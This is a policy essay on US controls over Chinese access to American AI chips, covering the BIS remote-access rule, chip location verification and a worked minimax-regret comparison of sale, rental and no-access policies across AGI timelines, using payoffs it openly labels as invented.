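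The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Twelve million units is the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is small by the standards of frontier AI. A training run that takes 100 days on 75,000 chips would take at least 27 years on 750.

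The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts providing the restricted access years after it bought its chips, it needs a licence at that point, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule covers intermediaries too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The rule's term for these models is "super intelligence", which covers ordinary AI, including software that recommends products to shoppers.

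The exemption for recommender systems helps online retailers and social media companies. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content or contains a model that can. A Chinese video app company could therefore rent chips abroad to choose which clips to show users, but not to generate clips.

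BIS named the five countries because it thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. It will judge licence applications partly by how well each country enforces its own export controls, and the commerce secretary can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Exports of such chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

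The rule does not close the rental market. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that it requires a licence rather than banning American chips, and BIS will review applications case by case. BIS used the same standard for the H200, when it approved 150,000 chips for Tencent alone. That is 200 times as many as Tencent could rent from a foreign data centre before the new rule applied. The government thus approved a large, irreversible sale and then restricted rentals, which it can cut off later. Part of the reason is that rented chips may be Blackwells, which are better than the H200.

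A court could also limit the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control access to computing power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but BIS acted before it became law. BIS now also maintains that an older rule always covered chips abroad if a Chinese company was the main remote user, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not an export. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that read the older rule more narrowly to disclose their violations.

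### How much compute a cut-off could remove

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). For that to happen, rented compute would have to grow in a year from a third to half the size of the compute inside China. It is unclear how far the estimate allows for the new rule, which would reduce the share if BIS refused most licences.

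Much of this growth has been in Southeast Asia. In January 2025, Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it belonged to American companies that were probably serving ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and much of the rest belonged to ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

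Ending rental works faster than any other chip control. A ban on sales leaves China with the chips it already has, so the shortage builds up over years. If every foreign data centre stopped serving Chinese companies, China would lose a quarter of its compute within months, and its remaining compute would have to grow by a third to make up the loss. This gives Washington a reason to leave rental open for now. It could wait until AGI seemed close and then remove that quarter at once, when Chinese developers had the least time to replace it.

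But this plan would fail if the important work were already finished. A company that rents thousands of chips for three months to train a model can copy the resulting weights to China, and ending its access in the fourth month does not undo the training. If the company is renting chips to run the model, however, a cut-off immediately reduces how many copies it can run abroad. In the example above, *f* is close to 1 for a finished training run but could be quite low for a service that depends on rented chips every day, so renting out chips for training is much closer to selling them.

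A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips can move its work to chips in China, including any H200s that Beijing lets in. Selling chips to China therefore weakens Washington's leverage from threatening to cut off rentals.

### Finding the customers and relying on foreign hosts

A government can only cut off customers it can identify. The new rule leaves much of the work of identifying them to suppliers, who must get records of each data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese owners control those customers. If a data centre refuses to give enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. This gives data centres a strong reason to cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that their records are true. Burga points out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand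 dollars.

A customer can also spread its work over several providers or countries, and none of them sees the total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 technical ways to monitor or restrict AI chips and considers customer checks fairly easy only when a single provider is involved. The November rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked to work as one, but it appears not to add up the capacity of unconnected providers. Ten contracts for 700 chips each would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running copies of a smaller one.

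Providers could watch for suspicious work as well as suspicious customers. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when customers split training between providers.

When the chips are in a data centre abroad, American officials who identify a customer still need someone there to cut off its access. They can give orders to a data centre in Virginia, but with a Malaysian one they rely mainly on the threat of refusing it more chips. That threat is powerful while the company is expanding but much weaker once it has all the chips it needs. The Commerce Department can also blacklist companies and restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has started to help. Its trade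 minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use.

Cooperation could be hardest to get when it matters most. If AGI seemed a few months away, Beijing would press the same governments to keep the chips running, and a host country might prefer not to take sides. A data centre run by a Chinese company would have little reason to obey. The current rule's 90 days would also be a long time in such a crisis, although BIS could set a shorter deadline.

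### Chips that report where they are

Engineers could make a sold chip somewhat more like a rented one by adding ways to track it or switch it off. Location verification is the simplest method. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Beijing is about 4,300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 29 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, and a reply in 5 milliseconds would show that the chip is somewhere else.

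Burga says that this method can locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of miles, and that the most advanced AI chips can already support it. An owner could avoid the test by disconnecting the chip, but its failure to respond would alert the authorities. Nvidia has built similar tracking software and offers it to customers, but it is optional, so a smuggler would not install it. An honest data centre operator could still use it to prove that its chips had not moved.

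The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, opposes it. SIA (2026) objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could damage trust in American chips. Burga shares part of this concern. He thinks a universal requirement would be reasonable for location checks, which use features that chips already have, but not for mechanisms that still need years of research.

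Location tracking does not prevent rental, however. If Alibaba rents a chip in Malaysia, tracking will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia. Location checks help to stop smuggling, but customer checks are still needed to find out who is using the chip.

Offline licensing would go further by requiring the chip to get a new digital permit at intervals. Without one, the chip would slow down or stop. In principle, this would make a sale revocable, so the official in the example could sell now and change her mind later. But Burga advises against relying on such features to sell chips to China or Russia, because a determined government might find a way around them. If it did, Washington would find out only when it tried to switch the chips off.

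He would use the features in countries that the US government trusts more. Under his proposal, companies in places such as Malaysia could import only 200 advanced chips a year without a licence, but 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to develop the features. When BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule, it abolished the licence exception he wanted to amend, but it could offer a similar bargain by approving licences more readily for chips whose location it can verify. The conditions on the H200 licences differ because BIS cannot disable a chip whose buyer breaks them.

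More ambitious controls will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure and report how much computing they have done would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread. If the work began in December 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, too late for a short timeline and for much of the medium band.

### The case for closing rental as well

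The main reason to end rental access is that it lets Chinese developers use better chips than any they can legally buy. Leading Chinese developers appear to have trained their latest models on Blackwells, though it is unclear whether they rented the chips or smuggled them. Either way, later rules cannot undo the training of those models.

Rental can also provide cover for smuggling. Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, also supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). A rental business gives a company a plausible reason to have both Chinese customers and thousands of chips, so inspectors may find it hard to tell whether it is renting out the chips or storing them to smuggle.

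Ending rental might also encourage Chinese chipmaking less than the original chip ban did, because Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. But it could improve Huawei's software. DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, while other large Chinese developers still depend heavily on Nvidia's software. If they lose their rented chips, more of them will have to learn to use Huawei's software.

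If AI timelines are long, the new rule's most important drawbacks are added paperwork and lost business. The paperwork applies to every large data centre that might have a Chinese customer, and a company in São Paulo or Jakarta that waits months for a licence may look for another supplier. Few other suppliers can offer comparable chips in 2026, but that could change well before 2040.

For an official who takes short timelines seriously, the case for closing large-scale rental is strong because training is so hard to undo. The case is weaker for customers who only run models, because the government can take that capacity away later. A Chinese company that serves its users from Malaysia also has more to lose from a cut-off than one that has moved everything to Huawei chips in China. BIS could refuse licences for large linked clusters and grant short, renewable ones for running models, although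 it would need reliable ways to tell the two apart. The November rule allows this approach but doesn't require it.

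## A worked regret table for four chip policies

An official deciding whether to sell chips to China, rent them out or refuse both has to compare the three options for several possible dates of AGI. Minimax regret and robust decision making suit this comparison. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) lists studies that apply minimax regret to monopoly pricing, contests and the approval of innovations, but a brief search of research papers and the web found no published regret table or robust-decision calculation for chip controls.

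### The nearest published models

The search may have missed one, but a post on the forum LessWrong also suggests that nobody has done this work. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes a computer model that would test AI policies against tens of thousands of scenarios. Its author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance, but is promoting the project and so has a reason to stress the gap. The post also shows how quickly scenarios multiply. If China attacked Taiwan, TSMC might destroy its factories, keep them running under military protection or lose them intact, and the United States might or might not have stockpiled chips beforehand. The author warns that think tanks sharing one model would all repeat its mistakes.

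Formal work on chip controls has mostly used game theory, which studies how each side's best move depends on the other's. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses Stackelberg games, in which one player moves before the other. The United States chooses how strict to be, on a sliding scale, and China responds. Yoon and colleagues (2026), whose model Ansari summarises, found that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. These models include China's response, which a table of fixed payoffs leaves out, but the findings don't show how the best policy changes with the date of AGI.

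*GPS-Bench* (2026) replaces the equations with AI agents playing 13 parties to the dispute over the 2022 chip controls, including both governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and the European Union. In ten rounds of persuasion, the agents changed position once in 370 moves with a DeepSeek model and 13 times in 390 with a Qwen model. The agent playing China's government wanted the American controls to continue because they justified self-reliance. These results show what language models have learned about the governments from the record, and the governments themselves may behave differently.

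### Four policies and their payoffs

The example below compares four policies, all of which keep the equipment controls. Under *open sale*, Chinese companies can buy any American AI chip. Under *capped sale*, they can buy a limited number of older chips, as the H200 rule allows, but cannot rent newer ones. Under *rental only*, they cannot buy chips but can rent them in data centres outside China, and the US government can end that access. Under *no access*, they can neither buy nor rent chips.

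The payoffs are invented to show the method. They measure how good each result is for the United States on a scale from 0 to 10. Each payoff is for a policy that stays in force until AGI arrives or, if it never does, for several decades.

| Policy | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Capped sale of older chips | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rental only | 7 | 7 | 5 |
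| No access | 10 | 9 | 1 |

On a short timeline, open sale gets the lowest score because Chinese companies could install the chips within a year and Washington could not get them back. Capped sale scores higher because it would leave the United States far more of its lead in new compute, by the Institute for Progress's method. Rental scores higher still because Washington can stop Chinese companies from running models on rented chips, though it cannot undo training they have finished.

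No access gets 10 because it is the best of the four policies, but it would not stop Chinese AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States, and says the main question is whether China can concentrate enough of its compute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of the decision to publish AI weights, says chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

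The policies rank in the same order on a medium timeline, but their scores are closer together. Chips sold in 2027 will be outdated by 2032, and the United States will have had several years of revenue from them. Access to newer chips would still matter, because the equipment controls should keep China short of good domestic chips into the early 2030s.

On a long timeline the order reverses. Open sale brings in decades of revenue and may slow the growth of Huawei and SMIC, while no access gives up the revenue and gives China more reason to replace American chips. Some evidence supports both effects. Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that American suppliers affected by export controls lost market value, revenue, profits, bank credit and jobs, but their capital spending remained stable, which suggests that the harm was mostly short-term.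 Liu, Liu and colleagues found that controls can speed up innovation in the country they target. Suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those products, though a company that has applied for a patent may still be far from having a working chip factory.

The think tank ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but calls cutting companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". That judgement fits the long-timeline column. In the short-timeline column, where AGI is two years away, an official who applied it would have to explain why lost sales matter more than a large lead in compute.

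### The regrets

The best payoffs are 10 on a short timeline, 9 on a medium one and 8 on a long one. A policy's regret on each timeline is the best payoff minus the policy's own payoff.

| Policy | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Capped sale of older chips | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Rental only | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| No access | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

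Rental is not the best policy on any timeline, but minimax regret selects it because its payoff is never more than 3 points below the best. Maximin also selects it, since its worst payoff is 5 and no other policy's worst payoff is above 4. Only rental passes a robustness test that accepts regrets of up to 3, though capped sale also passes if the limit is 6.

Rental stays in first place if any one number in the payoff table changes by two points. But capped sale would win if four scores each changed by one point, with open sale better and rental worse on a long timeline, and capped sale better and no access worse on a short one.

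An official who thinks AGI by 2028 is too unlikely to consider can delete the short column. Rental's largest regret is then still 3, compared with 4 for capped sale, so rental remains the best choice. If she deletes the long column instead, the no-access policy is best on both remaining timelines, so its regret is zero. The case for rental therefore depends on treating a long timeline as credible.

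### What probabilities would change

Expected value can pick any of three policies from the same payoffs.

| Chance of a short, medium and long timeline | Open sale | Capped sale | Rental only | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.3 | **6.7** |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 4.9 | 5.3 | **6.0** | 5.2 |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | **6.9** | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The best policy depends mostly on the chance of a long timeline. If the official splits the remaining probability equally between short and medium timelines, no access is best when that chance is below about 38%, rental is best between about 38% and 65%, and open sale is best above about 65%. Splitting the remainder differently can put the lower threshold anywhere from 33% to 43% and the upper one anywhere from 57% to 70%.

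Existing forecasts fall on different sides of these boundaries, although they concern different kinds of AI. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast would probably put the chance of a long timeline below a third and choose no access. Metaculus's median of 2032 implies a chance below 50%, which could favour either no access or rental. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Some of that 40% falls between 2036 and 2050, which still counts as a long timeline, so the implied chance of a long timeline is probably well above 60%, which would favour open sale.

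With these payoffs, capped sale never has the highest expected value, whatever the probabilities of the three timelines. A lottery with a 40% chance of open sale and a 60% chance of rental would have average payoffs of 4.2, 5.4 and 6.2 on the three timelines, slightly better than capped sale on each. An official who prefers capped sale must therefore dispute at least one of the scores or have a reason not included in the table, such as wanting a compromise that both parties in Congress would accept.

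### If the government enforces rental badly

Rental's score on a short timeline assumes that Washington can identify the customers and cut them off in time. Rental would still win if that score fell from 7 to 5, but would tie with capped sale if it fell to 4.

Suppose enforcement is worse than that, and rental scores 3, 5 and 5. Capped sale then dominates rental, because it matches rental on a medium timeline and beats it on the other two. The table below shows the largest regrets, first with all four policies and then without open sale.

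| Policy | Payoffs | Largest regret with open sale available | Largest regret without open sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 0, 3, 8 | 10 | Not available |
| Capped sale of older chips | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rental only, badly enforced | 3, 5, 5 | 7 | 7 |
| No access | 10, 9, 1 | 7 | 5 |

With all four policies available, minimax regret picks capped sale. If open sale is removed, it picks no access instead, although the payoffs of those two policies haven't changed. Open sale has the best payoff on a long timeline, 8, which gives no access a regret of 7 there. Without open sale, the best payoff on a long timeline is capped sale's 6, so the regret of no access falls to 5. The farmer showed the same menu dependence when she switched crops because of a seed she would never plant.

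Congress could cause this change by passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would make open sale unavailable for at least 18 months. An official following minimax regret would then have to end H200 sales as well, even though she had learned nothing new about the H200 from the law. She would find that decision hard to defend to Nvidia or to a court.

She could avoid the problem by comparing capped sale and no access directly. If short and medium timelines are equally likely, capped sale has the higher expected value when the chance of a long timeline is above 50%. Deleting open sale does not affect this comparison. She would need only a rough probability, enough to judge whether a long timeline is more likely than not.

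In the original example, where the government enforces rental well, removing the open-sale policy doesn't change the winner. If the no-access policy is removed instead, rental and capped sale tie, each with a largest regret of 3.

### If sales do not slow China's chip industry

Much of open sale's payoff on a long timeline comes from the assumption that it would hold back Chinese chipmakers, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 is evidence against this. If open sale slows indigenisation so little that its payoff on a long timeline is 5 instead of 8, rental dominates it, with the same payoff on a long timeline and a higher one on the other two. Even someone certain that AGI was far away would then have no reason in this table to choose open sale over rental. Rental's maximum regret is still the lowest of the four policies.

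But changing only open sale's score is inconsistent. If Beijing will replace American chips whatever Washington sells, capped sale also does less to slow that replacement, and no access does less to speed it up. Suppose that on a long timeline the payoff of capped sale falls from 6 to 5, the payoff of no access rises from 1 to 3, and the payoff of rental stays at 5.

| Policy | Payoffs | Largest regret |
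|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 0, 3, 5 | 10 |
| Capped sale of older chips | 4, 5, 5 | 6 |
| Rental only | 7, 7, 5 | 3 |
| No access | 10, 9, 3 | 2 |

The no-access policy now comes out best. It is still the worst policy on a long timeline because of lost revenue, but only by 2 points. Evidence about Chinese industrial policy can therefore change the choice even if the AI forecasts stay the same. That makes Huawei's orders and SMIC's investment plans worth watching, and both will be easier to measure than how close AGI is.

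### How much is at stake if AGI comes early

The table scores results on different timelines on one scale, so losing 7 points on a long timeline counts as just as bad for the United States as losing 7 points on a short one. This may be the hardest assumption to defend, because the loss on a long timeline is mainly chip revenue and market share, while the loss on a short timeline is a smaller lead over China when AGI arrives.

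Multiplying all the payoffs on short and medium timelines by the same number shows how much this matters. A multiplier of 2 means that, if AGI arrives by 2035, the choice of policy matters twice as much as the table assumes.

| Multiplier for short and medium timelines | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|
| Above 2.3 | No access |
| Between 0.5 and 2.3 | Rental only |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | Capped sale of older chips |
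| Below 0.2 | Open sale |

If a temporary lead could become a lasting one, as Amodei thinks, a multiplier of 2.3 is easy to exceed, and the rule selects no access whatever the probability of a short timeline. This result shows a weakness of the rule as much as it supports no access. Anyone who assumes large enough stakes in one scenario can make that scenario determine the choice of policy, unless the stakes in the others are equally large.

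Critics of the controls can argue for a small multiplier without mentioning timelines. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint because developers also improve AI through more efficient algorithms and better model designs. It cites DeepSeek as an example, and adds that a country gains from AI by spreading it through the economy, which smaller models can help to do. If extra chips give China little that it could not get in other ways, all four policies lead to similar results on a short timeline. When the multiplier falls below 0.5, minimax regret allows some sales.

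Chatham House is right that software has improved quickly, but American developers can also use these efficiency gains, and on more chips. It also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Its evidence therefore supports lowering the multiplier somewhat, but probably not to 0.2, at which minimax regret would favour open sale.

### A policy that changes later

Each policy in the table is permanent, although a government could refuse all access now and allow sales if AGI still seemed distant in 2029. The payoff of that policy would be 10 on a short timeline, the same as for no access. Its largest regret would be smaller than rental's if its payoff were more than 6 on a medium timeline and more than 5 on a long one.

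The condition is easier to meet on a long timeline, as long as Chinese companies still want the chips after a few years without them. On a medium timeline, the government might allow sales in 2029 and AGI might arrive in 2031. The policy's payoff might then be only 4 or 5, and rental would be the better choice.

### Whose payoffs count

All these scores are for the United States. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that American policy began in 2021 and 2022 with the aim of preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI, and later focused on China. Someone who still has the earlier aim, or who cares about people in every country, would need a different table.

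Some researchers do not count an American lead as a benefit in itself. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four strategies on the risks of losing control of AI, misuse, war between great powers, and harmful values or an authoritarian regime becoming permanent. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI much smarter than people to lead to human extinction by default. They rate an American government project to win the race as high-risk on everything except misuse. An internationally coordinated halt gets a middling rating for permanent harmful values or authoritarian rule and low ratings for the other three risks. The ratings are their own judgements, and they admit that a halt would be hard to achieve.

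If AGI by 2028 would end in disaster under all four chip policies, each policy has zero regret on the short timeline, so the outcome these researchers fear most doesn't affect the minimax regret choice. With the original scores for the other two timelines, rental would still have the lowest maximum regret. The researchers would instead have to ask whether chip policy makes a halt more likely.

The answer depends partly on whether pressure makes Beijing more willing to cooperate, as Wildeford thinks, or less willing, as Manheim does. Sullivan and Feldman, in the article reposted by Kritik Bakis, think an agreement on restraint would be fragile if AI is hard to copy, because each side could gain by breaking it and racing ahead. They think a deal is more viable if AI is easy to copy, because both countries would then fear its spread to terrorists and rogue states. This is some reason to doubt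 that a larger American lead makes agreement easier.

Inspectors can check a limit on AI training more easily if they know where the chips are. Ansari argues that this kind of verification depends on chipmaking staying concentrated in a few companies. In 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors. If China builds a large chip industry, a future treaty will be harder to verify, which gives people who want a treaty a further reason to worry about indigenisation. Rental may suit them, because the chips stay in data centres outside China, where inspectors could probably reach them. But Ansari also expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets Washington switch those chips off.

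The payoffs below, also invented, show how the choice could change. The first two rows measure progress towards US–China cooperation on AI risk, and the last measures the welfare of people everywhere. Each cell gives payoffs for short, medium and long timelines.

| What the scores measure | Open sale | Capped sale | Rental only | No access | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, if pressure brings China to the table | 0, 2, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 6, 5 | 10, 9, 4 | No access |
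| Cooperation, if pressure drives China away | 3, 4, 6 | 5, 5, 6 | 8, 7, 6 | 4, 4, 2 | Rental only |
| Global welfare | 3, 5, 9 | 5, 6, 7 | 6, 7, 6 | 5, 5, 1 | Capped sale |

Two people who want cooperation can therefore choose opposite policies because they disagree about how Beijing responds to pressure. *GPS-Bench* is slightly discouraging for both, since none of the 77 coalitions its agents formed around joint projects had members from both the American and Chinese sides.

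In the global welfare row, a gain for American companies at the expense of Chinese ones largely cancels out, so the policies differ less if AGI comes early. Open sale scores only 3 on a short timeline because more compute on both sides could make a race faster and less careful. No access scores 5 because it slows one side but could raise the risk of war over Taiwan. On a long timeline, open sale scores 9 because Chinese users also benefit from cheaper and better AI. Capped sale has the smallest maximum regret, at 2, compared with 3 for open sale and rental. Someone who believes Chinese leadership in AI would entrench authoritarian rule worldwide would score no access much higher on a short timeline, and could make the same choice as an American official.

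Other countries' interests also differ from those of the United States and China. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, a summary of a Foreign Affairs article by Winter-Levy and Leicht, says that countries can get access to AI by aligning with one of the two powers, but lose some independence by doing so. Malaysia and Brazil would gain investment under the rental policy and lose it under the no-access policy. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable American policy, according to Chatham House, because changes in the chip rules disrupt their industrial plans. These three countries might prefer any one of the four policies, kept for ten years, to repeated switching between them.
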